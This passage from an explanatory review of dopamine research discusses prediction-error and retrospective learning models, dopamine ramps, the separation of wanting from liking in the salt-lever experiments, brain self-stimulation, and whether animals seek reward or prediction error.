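Research on rats supports the opposite conclusion. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies* describes a similar experiment in which two cues predicted different foods and one of the foods also came without a cue. A causal learning model fit the dopamine responses better than a standard reinforcement learning model did.

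Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) replied to Qian and colleagues for the retrospective camp in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They suggest that the mice treated odours A and C partly as the same cue, a smell that comes before water. With odour C present, such a smell still preceded every reward, which would have protected the response to odour A. Some evidence supports this, since the mice learned about odour C unusually fast and Qian and colleagues' own networks represented the two odours almost identically. But the original retrospective model did not include this generalization, and adding it after the fact is the same kind of repair that the retrospective camp objects to when its opponents choose a convenient set of states.

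A stronger argument in the same paper is a new prediction about forgetting. Animals that stop responding to a cue because its reward no longer comes usually relearn very quickly when the reward returns, so some memory must have survived. In the retrospective model, it survives because the backward association changes only when rewards arrive. The model therefore predicts that erasing the association requires rewards that come without the cue.

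Jeong and colleagues taught mice that either of two tones, A and B, could lead to sugar. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking. A second group heard tone A without sugar, mixed with trials in which tone B was still rewarded. When the original arrangement returned, the first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had the first time, and 40 percent of its mice never relearned tone A. Suppressing the dopamine response to the sugar that followed tone B preserved the memory of tone A.

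The main rival explanation is that animals keep separate forecasts for different hidden situations. Mice that still got sugar after tone B might have assumed that the situation was unchanged, and so overwritten their old forecast for tone A. To test this, the researchers gave another group five days of tone A alone before starting sessions with tone B and sugar. On that explanation, the old forecast should have been stored by then, but the later rewards still erased it.

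The theory predicted this odd result in advance, which is impressive. But the result, like most of the other evidence for the theory described here, comes from the laboratory that proposed the theory. At present the retrospective model has the better record of surprising predictions, while temporal-difference learning with carefully chosen states better explains Qian and colleagues' data as they stand. An experiment that prevented the mice from confusing the two odours, perhaps by replacing odour C with a light, would help to decide whether the 2026 reply is correct.

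### Dopamine ramps

In 2013 researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This seems to contradict the idea that dopamine encodes prediction errors, since predictable errors should disappear with learning. Some researchers concluded that the rise reflects value or motivation instead.

Dudhabhate and Costa note that a small change to the standard theory can produce ramps. If an animal's sense of how close it is to the goal grows more and more steeply, its estimates of value at successive steps might be 1, 2, 4 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prediction errors between them are 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2, which form a ramp. Theorists then have to explain why learning doesn't correct the estimates, and they have suggested several reasons, including lapses of memory and uncertainty about position that new sights keep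 reducing.

None of this explained why ramps appear in some experiments and not in others. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, played mice an eight-second tone before giving them sugar water. Ramps appeared only if the pitch changed as the sugar water approached and the gap between trials was short, averaging 8 seconds instead of 55. They appeared on the first day of short gaps and vanished on the first day of long ones. The mice licked about as much in anticipation with both gaps, so a general change in eagerness probably wasn't the cause. Mice running down a virtual corridor also showed ramps when the gaps were short, although these came and went more gradually.

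Floeder and colleagues had predicted this from the retrospective model, in which animals keep shorter memories when events are more frequent. Other explanations now need to account for the finding, though it doesn't refute them. It also doesn't fit every earlier result, since ramps in some navigation tasks fade with practice even though the gaps stay the same.

### Different neurons, different signals

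Even in the original recordings, not every dopamine neuron showed the classic responses. Later work has found dopamine neurons that track movement or the recent history of rewards. Others respond when an animal receives a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are equally good. When researchers make a particular reward less valuable to an animal, the dopamine response to it drops immediately, whereas a value learned from experience should change only gradually.

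According to Dudhabhate and Costa, several groups have dealt with such findings by proposing that the brain learns many values in parallel, each with its own error. Together, these errors could show what kind of reward had arrived, which a single error can't do. But they also make the theory harder to test, because with enough separate errors a theorist could fit almost any pattern of activity. The proposal is therefore useful only if theorists specify in advance which neurons carry which error.

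### Where the theories agree

Dopamine isn't a measure of pleasure in any of these theories. A neutral cue that appears out of sequence can trigger a dopamine response, and so can a movement that a mouse doesn't usually make. In the retrospective model, the causes of even a painful event can be worth learning, and Burke and colleagues found that their timing rule also applied when mice learned to expect electric shocks.

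The sugar experiments point in the same direction. The inexperienced mice licked eagerly from the first drop, when their dopamine responses were still small, and suppressing dopamine as the sugar arrived did not stop other mice from drinking it. If the dopamine response were the pleasure of the sugar, it would be strange for mice to be so eager for the first drops. This evidence about pleasure is only indirect, though, because licking to drink is not a measure of liking.

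## Whether wanting is the same as learned value

Dopamine might both teach an animal what to expect and draw it towards rewards. In 2003 the neuroscientists Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed that a single process does both. Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues argue against this idea in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). They summarize it as the claim that the wanting a cue triggers is simply V, the value the animal has learned for that cue from prediction errors.

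A single dopamine burst, whose size matches the value of an unexpected cue, could then both correct the animal's earlier predictions and bias it towards the cue now. The pizzeria's sign would attract the woman exactly as strongly as she had learned to value it from earlier slices.

The proposal also explains why rats on a dopamine blocker gradually stop pressing a lever instead of stopping all at once. Berridge and Robinson had suggested that each reward renews the attraction of its cues, and that this requires dopamine. In McClure and colleagues' version, this renewal is just a prediction error raising V.

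This view is attractively simple and can be tested. The learned value, V, changes only when experience produces a new prediction error. If an animal's wanting changes before any such experience, wanting can't be the stored V.

### A cue for very salty water

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran this test on twelve rats. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Robinson who developed the theory of addiction with Berridge.) A lever slid out of the wall with a sound, then a tube delivered salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and normal rats gape when they taste it. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats received the liquids regardless of what they did.

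The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. The next day, the salt lever came out with no salt water after it. The first time it appeared, the rats went to it and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the metal wasn't salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not reliably change, so they weren't just more excitable.

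Later that day the researchers resumed the salt water, and the rats made about 40 times as many liking reactions to it as on any earlier day. But tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Several days later, when the rats were no longer short of sodium, the lever partly repelled them again, though they had not tasted such strong salt water in the meantime.

A stored value can't do this. Every prediction error from the salt water had pushed V(lever) down, and nothing had happened since to push it up. Temporal-difference learning would have made the lever attractive only after the rats had tasted the salt in their new condition and found it good.

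A defender could reply that the rat's bodily condition is part of the state, so the lever combined with sodium deficiency is a new state with its own value. But that value should be roughly neutral if the rat treated the situation as unfamiliar, and negative if it generalized from earlier encounters with the lever. Neither value explains why the rats rushed to this lever and ignored the one that predicted nothing.

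An earlier experiment used tones, which a rat can't approach or chew. Neurons in the ventral pallidum responded strongly to a tone for sugar but not to a tone for salt. Once the rats were short of sodium, the neurons responded at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted salt in that state.

Over 80 percent of Robinson and Berridge's rats also made liking reactions to the salt lever itself, so neither experiment cleanly separates wanting from liking.

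### Rescaling what the animal has learned

Zhang and colleagues keep the learned value but add a step between learning and wanting. In their model, the wanting that a cue triggers is

Ṽ(s) = κr + γV(s′), or Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

- **Ṽ(s)** is the strength of the wanting.
- **r** is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue.
- **κ** (kappa) is a positive number that represents the animal's current bodily state. It is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, higher if a need or a drug makes the reward more attractive, and lower if the animal has had its fill.
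- **γV(s′)** is the discounted value of whatever comes next, as before.

The multiplying version describes ordinary changes in appetite. If the woman has learned a reward of 2 for pizza and has skipped lunch, κ might be 1.5, which makes her wanting 3. After three slices, κ might fall to 0.1 and her wanting to 0.2. Each kind of reward has its own κ, so a shortage of sodium can change wanting for the salt lever without affecting wanting for the sugar lever.

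Multiplication can't explain the salt lever, however. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the learned value of a cue for unpleasant salt levels off at −1.3. Ignoring later rewards, the two versions give these results (log is the natural logarithm):

| κ | Multiplying: −1.3 × κ | Adding: −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −3.60 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 4 | −5.20 | 0.09 |
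| 5 | −6.50 | 0.31 |

Multiplying by a large κ makes the lever more repulsive, and multiplying by a small one makes it nearly neutral, but no positive κ makes it attractive. Adding log κ instead makes the lever attractive once κ exceeds about 3.7 (log κ > 1.3).

A negative κ would also turn −1.3 into a positive number, but it would reverse the order of the animal's preferences. Suppose weak, medium and strong salt water are worth −0.2, −0.7 and −1.3. Multiplying by −1 would make the strongest the best, whereas when real animals come to want things they used to avoid, the option that was least bad often remains the favourite. Adding the same amount to all three values preserves their order.

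The model also predicts how κ affects wanting when two cues appear one after the other before sugar. In the multiplying version, κ rescales only the reward that directly follows a cue. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, wanting for the first cue is 0.9 whatever κ is, because no reward directly follows it, and wanting for the second cue equals κ. Doubling κ from 1 to 2 should therefore double wanting for the second cue and leave wanting for the first unchanged.

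Recordings from the ventral pallidum roughly fit this. The neurons normally responded most to the first cue, as a prediction error signal would. In rats given amphetamine, or sensitized to it by earlier doses, the responses shifted towards the second cue from its first presentations onward, while the response to sugar stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this supports their model only if wanting peaks at the second cue. The rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish more often during that cue.

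The weakest part of the model is κ. Nobody measured it independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and a theorist has to know whether a cue's value changed sign before choosing between multiplying and adding.

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, show that multiplication is enough if salt water has more than one attribute. In their example, strong salt water supplies sodium, worth 1, but risks leaving too much salt in the blood, worth −1. Moderately salty water supplies sodium worth 0.5 and carries no such risk. The animal multiplies the risk by 2 and the sodium by its current need. If the need is 1, the moderate water is worth 0.5 and the strong water 1 − 2 = −1. If the need rises to 3, they are worth 1.5 and 3 − 2 = 1, so the strong water is now attractive but still second best. This is neater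 than switching formulas, though with these numbers the strong water becomes the better option once the need exceeds 4.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning offers a more principled way to get such numbers, by defining reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit. In the simplest version, if the ideal sodium level is 10 and a rat is at 4, a drink that adds 3 reduces the deficit from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. For a rat already at 10, the same drink overshoots by 3, so the reward is −3.

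In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) used this idea to reproduce rats' preference for sodium over potassium and the way their dopamine responses to sodium grow with need. They say the framework also accounts for incentive salience, but in the version they simulated, the value of an action changes only after the simulated rat has taken it. This version explains why salt is rewarding to a deficient rat that tastes it, but not why the rat approaches the lever beforehand.

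### Whether planning could explain the result

A model-based system, or planner, predicts what will happen and then evaluates how good that would be. Such a system seems well suited to the salt problem, because it can predict salt when the lever appears and value the lever highly when the body needs salt.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) accept part of this explanation. A stored value of −1.3 doesn't record what was unpleasant, so nothing connects it to a shortage of sodium. The rats must have remembered that the lever signaled saltiness in particular. The κ model also needs this memory to apply the κ for salt to the right lever.

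But knowing that salt is coming isn't enough, because a planner that judges salt by past experience has only unpleasant memories of it. Rats do sometimes seem limited in this way. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Steven Byrnes, 2024) contrasts the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested them thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty pressed much more. The others had apparently not worked out that sugar water is especially good for a thirsty rat.

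A more capable planner could calculate the value of salt from the body's current needs instead of looking it up in memory. Zhang and colleagues concede that this might explain their results, but point out that cue-triggered wanting fades almost as soon as the cue disappears. If a planner had calculated that salt was now valuable, the wanting should last longer than that. The nibbling is even harder to explain as planning, because chewing a metal lever doesn't produce salt.

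Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain with the aim of controlling future brain-like AI, thinks timing may explain the difference between the two experiments. In his account, the learning parts of the brain send specific predictions, such as "salt is about to arrive", to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The prediction is the same whether or not the rat needs salt, but the innate circuits respond to it differently. Such predictions fade quickly with delay and distraction. The salt water arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

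An earlier observation by Balleine supports this. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but they did not then open the flap. Their motivation adjusted to their bodily state only for the last step before the food. The smell of food behind the flap could also explain this, but a later experiment designed to examine the difference found that earlier experience in the relevant state mattered less for almost immediate outcomes than for distant ones. The multiplying version of the κ model is similar because it rescales only the next reward.

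### Whether the change depends on dopamine

If wanting is a dopamine process, dopamine should be involved in the rats' sudden attraction to salt, but the evidence is mixed. Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in a separate group of rats. Fos rose more than fourfold in the ventral tegmental area when sodium-deficient rats saw the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge note that deficiency alone produced no significant rise there. But that area also contains neurons other than dopamine neurons, so this is only indirect evidence about dopamine.

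In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recorded directly from dopamine neurons. In six rats, the neurons' activity fell below baseline when the animals tasted salt in their normal state. When the same rats were short of sodium, salt raised the activity even more than sugar did.

The researchers then blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens of six other rats. Sodium-deficient rats drank as much salt water as before. The drug evidently had an effect, because they drank less plain water. Switching off the accumbens altogether did reduce how often rats began drinking salt water, so the region matters for salt appetite even if dopamine's action there doesn't.

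This is a problem for the view that all wanting depends on dopamine in the accumbens, but less of a problem for the explanation of the salt lever. Dopamine seems to matter most when an animal has to respond to a cue or make an effort, and these rats had free access to a familiar salt solution. Nobody in these studies blocked dopamine while rats encountered a salt cue in the new state, which would be the more relevant test.

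Whatever dopamine's role, the salt-lever experiment shows that wanting can differ from stored value, but not that it usually does. When κ is 1, Zhang and colleagues' equation reduces to ordinary temporal-difference learning, so McClure and colleagues may have described most of everyday life correctly. If the woman passes the pizzeria about as hungry as usual, what she has learned about its pizza may be enough to explain why she wants it.

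### What liking is for

If learned value and bodily state together determine what an animal pursues, it isn't obvious why it would also have a pleasure reaction. Peter Dayan's *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) proposes that liking is an early guess about how good something will turn out to be.

Animals need food for its nutrients, but the gut takes so long to assess them that the animal faces a credit assignment problem. Taste is immediate and usually a good guide. An animal that treats sweetness as provisional evidence of nutrition can learn from a meal right away and correct itself later if the taste was misleading.

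Programmers use a similar trick called shaping, which means giving a learner extra rewards along the way to a distant goal. It can easily go wrong. In a well-known case, a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its destination but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles. The computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues devised a version that avoids this, potential-based shaping. With no discounting, it changes the prediction error to

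δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Here φ (phi) is a rough initial guess at how good each state is. The learner gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher φ and a penalty for moving to one with a lower φ. A program that rode in a circle would end with the same φ it started with, so the bonuses and penalties would cancel out.

In Dayan's account, the liking reaction reflects the change in φ. He compares liking to a loan that later signals have to repay. Suppose a rat bites into a sweet food for the first time, and φ rises from 0 to 1. All the learned values are still 0, so δ is 1 and the rat immediately starts to learn that getting this food is good. When digestion is complete, φ returns to 0. If the food was nutritious, r is 1 at that point, so δ = 1 + (0 − 1) = 0 and there is nothing to correct. If the food contained only artificial sweetener, r is 0 and δ is −1. Over repeated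 meals, that negative error moves back to the bite and cancels the early gain.

He simulated three flavours to show what this implies:

| Flavour | Sweetness (φ) | Nutrition (r) | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet but empty | 2 | 0 | Rises quickly, then falls to 0 |
| Nutritious but not sweet | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly to a high level |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays there |

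An animal could thus come to want something it doesn't much like, or like something it won't work for. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested these three flavours together, but researchers have separated taste from nutrition in other ways. In one method, a rat licks one liquid while a tube delivers a different one to its stomach. Such studies suggest that what reaches the gut influences long-term consumption more than taste does. In another study, the sweetener sucralose released as much dopamine in the ventral striatum as sugar did, as we would expect if a pleasant taste contributes to the prediction error before any signal arrives from the gut.

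The proposal also helps explain two earlier findings that seem to conflict. Dopamine has little effect on rats' liking reactions, yet the things animals learn to pursue are usually pleasant. If liking is an input to the dopamine system, blocking dopamine would leave the pleasure intact but prevent the animal from learning from it.

One difficulty is that the initial guess about a food's value has to last until digestion is complete, and the gut's signal then has to be linked to the right food. When researchers gave animals nutritious and empty pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often failed to connect each pellet with its effects. Another difficulty is that liking may be less editable than the title of Dayan's essay suggests. Illness can turn liking into disgust, but learning that a new flavour is nutritious mostly increases wanting and affects liking much less.

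The account also fits food better than drugs. On this view, wanting draws on better information than liking and eventually reflects what is good for the body, but in addiction wanting goes wrong.

### Pleasure as an input to motivation

Byrnes also separates pleasure from motivation, but he combines them differently. His central quantity is valence, which is roughly how motivating a thought is. The brain has a learned guess, much like V, about the valence of each thought. The innate circuits supply a second signal, pleasure or displeasure, and the actual valence is a weighted average of the guess and this signal.

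Suppose someone who is cold thinks of going upstairs for a sweater. The learned guess is 4, because sweaters have helped before, but the climb is mildly unpleasant, at −2. If the guess has a weight of three quarters, the valence is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 2.5, so the person goes. This is an ordinary case of wanting without liking, with no drug or brain lesion involved.

The weights change with the situation. When a thirsty person feels water on their tongue, the innate signal dominates and trains the learned guess to match it. When someone is working on a math problem, the innate circuits receive little relevant input, so the learned guess largely determines the valence, and later guesses correct earlier ones, as in temporal-difference learning.

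Many people object that they enjoy friendship and discovery, and that no innate circuit could recognize these. Byrnes answers that the circuits are innate but many of their inputs are learned, so a thought about being liked could set off an innate reaction much as food does. This is possible, but he admits that he doesn't know how most of these social reactions work, and he gave about a 30 percent chance that he would come to see his account of pleasure as wrong in an important way.

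For both Dayan and Byrnes, pleasure helps to train motivation but isn't the same thing. They differ over what can overrule pleasure. In Dayan's account, signals from the gut can show that a pleasant taste was misleading, and the learned value then falls to zero even if the taste is as pleasant as ever. In Byrnes's account, pleasure keeps raising the learned value for as long as it lasts, so something that remains pleasant should normally still be wanted to some degree.

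Dayan's sweet but nutrient-free flavour could help decide between his view and Byrnes's if researchers counted rats' liking reactions as well as their choices. If the rats still licked their lips at the flavour but had entirely stopped seeking it, that would support Dayan. Byrnes could reply that the innate circuits also respond to the lack of nutrients, but he would then have to explain why this response reduced the rats' motivation but not their pleasure.

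## What seeking reward could mean for a brain

An animal may not be seeking pleasure even if pleasure helps to train its motivation. The woman who returns to the pizzeria might want the pizza, the enjoyment of eating it, or some event in her own brain. Or past rewards might have shaped her to turn in when she sees the sign, without having reward in mind. Reward-seeking means choosing actions based on beliefs about what will bring reward, so this last case doesn't count.

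### Five possible targets

An ordinary slice of pizza brings food, enjoyment and changes in the brain together, so we can't tell from her visits which of them she is after. We could tell from choices in which she could have one without the others, even if some of those choices are imaginary.

| Target | A choice that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| An outcome in the world, such as eating pizza | Choosing the pizza over a pill that gives the same enjoyment without it |
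| Felt pleasure | Choosing the pill |
| Primary reward (r) | Choosing a device that makes the brain register a good meal, with no meal and no conscious enjoyment |
| Prediction error (δ) | Paying to forget how good the pizza is before eating it again |
| Being reinforced | Choosing a treatment that strengthens whatever habit she has just exercised and does nothing else |

Being reinforced is the oddest of these targets. Reinforcement makes a brain more likely to repeat an action, and an animal can undergo this change without aiming at it, much as a child grows without aiming to be taller. (The AI researcher Alex Turner has made a similar point about artificial agents.)

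These choices are informative only if she knows what each option does. Few people have any beliefs about r, because it is a theorist's shorthand. Someone who has never heard of r can't choose an action in order to increase it, even if everything she pursues happens to increase it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the woman must choose between eating the pizza with her mouth numbed by a dentist's injection, which would give her no pleasure, and having the pleasure without the pizza. If she isn't hungry and has no friends waiting for her there, she may well prefer the pleasure. But a parent who wants a sick child to recover would not accept a drug that only made it feel as though the child had recovered. The same person can evidently seek pleasure in one case and an outcome in another, so there may be no single thing she seeks.

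Someone who seeks a treat they fully predict doesn't seem to be seeking prediction error. In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, Schultz (2024) says he will always go for good pieces of chocolate, even if they are no better than he predicted, "simply because I like them so much". Such pieces produce no error when he eats them, so he can't be eating them for the error.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who cared only about prediction errors would eat the chocolate too. Suppose he expects a reward of 5. If he eats the chocolate, the error is 5 − 5 = 0, but if he leaves it, the error is 0 − 5 = −5. It would be better to test him before he sees the chocolate, by offering him a way to forget how good it is.

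The last case is something rewarding that a person has never encountered. A European in 1400 might have loved chocolate, but could not have wanted it or planned to get it, because nobody there had heard of it. The person's brain already had whatever would have made the first taste rewarding, but this did not give them the goal of eating chocolate. Curiosity or a general aim, such as finding new pleasures, could have led someone to try unfamiliar foods.

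People can hear about a reward without learning its value. For example, they can read that cocaine is intensely pleasurable without starting to crave it. So what a person's brain would find rewarding, what the person believes would be rewarding and what the person pursues can all differ.

### Self-stimulation with electrodes

Some animals have had a real version of the device in the table. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with an electrode in certain parts of the brain would return to where they had received a pulse of current, and would press a lever to get more. Researchers soon began calling these areas pleasure centres. Schultz notes that many of the effective sites lie near the cell bodies or axons of dopamine neurons.

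Stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a fibre tract connecting the midbrain and forebrain, produced some of the most dramatic results. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that ran uphill and leapt over hurdles to reach the lever, or endured shocks to their feet. Given unlimited access, rats might press for 24 hours or more until they collapsed from exhaustion. In an unpublished anecdote, a macaque gripped the control so tightly that the experimenter couldn't pull it away. A mechanic at the air-force base where they worked solved the problem with a motor built to retract an aeroplane's landing gear.

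These animals were certainly motivated, but how hard an animal works measures wanting, not liking. The results also do not show that dopamine was responsible, since an electrode excites any suitable fibre nearby. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* concludes that the pursuit of brain stimulation need not depend on a stage of dopamine neurons.

A few people have had similar electrodes and could describe what it was like. The philosopher Peter Carruthers discusses two of these studies, from 1972 and 1986, in an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*. Patients who were given a button stimulated themselves almost continually, sometimes ignoring everything else. Carruthers, following a later review by Berridge and Kringelbach, says the patients showed little sign of enjoyment and mainly felt an urge to press again.

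That would be wanting with almost no liking, but the evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Robert Heath, who ran the earlier study, said one patient reported pleasure. The patients were few and ill, and the current was no more selective than in rats. Schultz points out that nobody has tested whether humans will work to stimulate their dopamine neurons specifically.

### Self-stimulation with light

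Optogenetics removes one of these problems, because the light affects only the chosen neurons. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice could press two levers, one of which triggered five seconds of dopamine stimulation. They quickly learned to press that lever and showed no sign of having had enough. When the experimenters swapped the levers for three mice, all three changed their preference.

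There are at least three explanations for behaviour like this. The mice might have pursued the burst of dopamine as an outcome. The burst might have made the lever itself attractive, as a cue for food becomes attractive to a sign-tracking rat. Or it might have strengthened the act of pressing, without the mice expecting anything. The swap doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the attraction and the habit could each have moved to the new lever when the stimulation did.

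*Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* (Wolff and Saunders, 2024) tested how much rats' effort to get dopamine stimulation depends on cues. Rats could poke their noses into a hole to have a laser stimulate their dopamine neurons for one second, and for some rats a light and a tone came with the stimulation. Rats without these cues still poked more than control rats whose neurons didn't respond to the laser, but rats with the cues poked far more. They also kept poking during the stimulation, when further pokes did nothing.

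The light and tone mattered a lot to the rats, even though the burst was the same without them. That is hard to explain if the rats were seeking only the burst. Perhaps dopamine made the cues attractive, and the rats worked partly for the cues. The cues may also have helped the rats work out which action had caused the stimulation. Even the rats without cues could feel themselves moving, so they always had some signal.

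The most direct test of what a rat expects is in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024), which used Pavlovian-instrumental transfer with two rewards. Eleven rats learned that one sound predicted sugar pellets and another predicted dopamine stimulation, and that one lever produced pellets and another produced stimulation. In the test, both levers were present. If a rat thinks of stimulation as a particular outcome, it should press the stimulation lever rather than the pellet lever when it hears the sound that predicted stimulation.

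The result depended on how fast the neurons fired. Six rats received 20 pulses a second, close to the rate of a natural prediction error. The stimulation lasted a second, though, while natural errors last about a third to two thirds of a second. These rats pressed for stimulation when every press produced it. When it took an average of five or ten presses, they largely gave up, though they kept working for pellets. The sound paired with stimulation did not make them press either lever more. The other five rats received 50 pulses a second, which is faster than natural bursts but typical of self-stimulation studies. They worked hard for stimulation, and the sound paired with it increased their pressing on the correct lever.

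The slower stimulation was strong enough to affect learning. In another group of rats, it reversed blocking, so they learned to connect a redundant sound with a particular food. When the researchers then made that food unappealing by pairing it with illness, the rats responded less to the sound, which shows that the stimulation had led them to learn about the food.

These groups were small, but Millard and colleagues found the same weak response to 20 pulses a second in a second set of rats. So at close to natural rates, a burst of dopamine can teach an animal what to expect even when the animal will do little work to get it. At 50 pulses a second, the rats seem to have pursued the stimulation as an outcome, but they may have been seeking some unusual sensation it caused rather than a prediction error itself.

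### Schultz's argument for ever better rewards

Schultz gives dopamine a larger role, arguing that animals are drawn to whatever excites their dopamine neurons and avoid whatever inhibits them. Since these neurons respond to the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted, this attraction should lead animals to better and better rewards.

If the woman expects a slice worth 4 and gets one worth 6, the error is 2. Over a few visits her expectation rises to 6, so the same slice produces no error and she needs a slice worth 8 to get another error of 2. The cycle repeats until she can't find anything better. If the pizza gets worse, her expectation falls, and the next decent slice can more easily exceed it and restart the cycle. A thermostat also corrects errors, but always toward the same setting, whereas her expectation has no fixed limit.

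Schultz considers whether an animal attracted to bursts of dopamine might keep gambling for a smaller reward. Suppose the woman can choose between a safe reward of 5 and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal odds. Once she knows both, the safe reward produces no error when it arrives, while the gamble produces a positive error of 1 half the time, however often she plays. Schultz replies that an animal might keep gambling for a while, but the cue for the safe reward predicts a larger reward, so it should produce a larger burst and eventually lead the animal to choose the safe reward.

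This is a reasonable answer, but it explains the choice mostly by learned value. The animal chooses the safe cue because it has learned that the cue is worth 5 and the gamble only 1. The errors taught it those values, but it doesn't have to be pursuing errors when it chooses. Even an animal that did pursue them would have no reason to prefer the gamble unless it ignored disappointments, because the gamble also produces an error of −1 half the time.

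"Attracted to dopamine" can mean that dopamine trains animals to choose better rewards, or that animals choose rewards for the dopamine. The first is enough to produce Schultz's cycle if the animal sometimes tries new things. His evidence for the second is mainly self-stimulation, and Millard and colleagues' results weaken that evidence at natural firing rates. Schultz also likes chocolate when it is predictable, and he takes this as a sign that the brain has other ways of pursuing reward.

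He also suggests that the cycle makes people restless and greedy, because each improvement soon becomes the new standard. That is plausible, but it extends a finding about brief bursts of neural firing to whole economies.

### When seeking errors amounts to seeking reward

There is a mathematical reason why the two targets are so hard to tell apart. Take an episode of three steps, starting in state s₀ and ending in s₃. Discounting each error by how late it comes gives:

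δ₀ = r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)

γδ₁ = γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)

γ²δ₂ = γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃) − γ²V(s₂)

When we add the three lines, γV(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²V(s₂). The value of s₃ is 0, because the episode is over and no more reward can follow. This leaves:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂) − V(s₀)

The same cancellation works for any number of steps, so the discounted errors add up to the total discounted reward minus what the learner expected at the start.

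For example, let γ be 0.9. The woman values the corner where she is standing at 5 and the door of the pizzeria at 8, and the pizza will bring a reward of 10. Walking to the door produces an error of 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, and eating produces an error of 10 − 8 = 2. The discounted total of the errors is 2.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 4, which equals the discounted reward minus the value of the corner, 0.9 × 10 − 5. If she had valued the door at 3, the errors would have been −2.3 and 7, but their discounted total would still have been 4.

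Her expectation on the corner is the same whatever she does next, so subtracting it can't change which plan is best. Dinners with discounted rewards of 12 and 6 would give her total errors of 7 and 1. As long as that first expectation is fixed, a perfect error-seeker and a perfect reward-seeker would make the same choices.

They differ if the agent can change its expectations. If the woman could lower the value she assigns to the corner from 5 to 0, the same pizza would give her a total error of 9 instead of 4. This would bring a reward-seeker no extra reward, and it might do harm, because poor estimates lead to poor choices.

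Bad news wouldn't work, however. If a stranger told her that the pizzeria had closed, the drop in her expectation would itself be a negative error. Ignoring discounting, she would lose 5 on hearing the news and gain 10 on finding the place open, for a total of 5, the same as without the news. To raise the total, she would have to lower her expectation without producing an error, for example by forgetting.

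The targets also differ over many evenings, because each error changes the next expectation. Suppose she starts with an expectation of 4, has a pizza worth 8 every night and corrects half the error each time. Her errors are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to 8. In general, the total is the rise in her expectation divided by the learning rate, here (8 − 4) / 0.5. Once her expectation is close to 8, more of the same pizza would add almost nothing for an error-seeker, while a reward-seeker would still collect 8 every night. Alternating bad weeks with good ones wouldn't help an error-seeker, since the disappointments would cancel the surprises. Only better pizza would raise her total further, as in Schultz's cycle.

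### Agents that choose their own goals

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose its own goals instead of having a programmer set them. He proposes that it should choose the goals from which it expects the largest total prediction error. In his model, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its chosen goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that picked goals by value alone would keep choosing the nearest easy one. It would solve a maze and then stay at the exit, or walk the same route forever.

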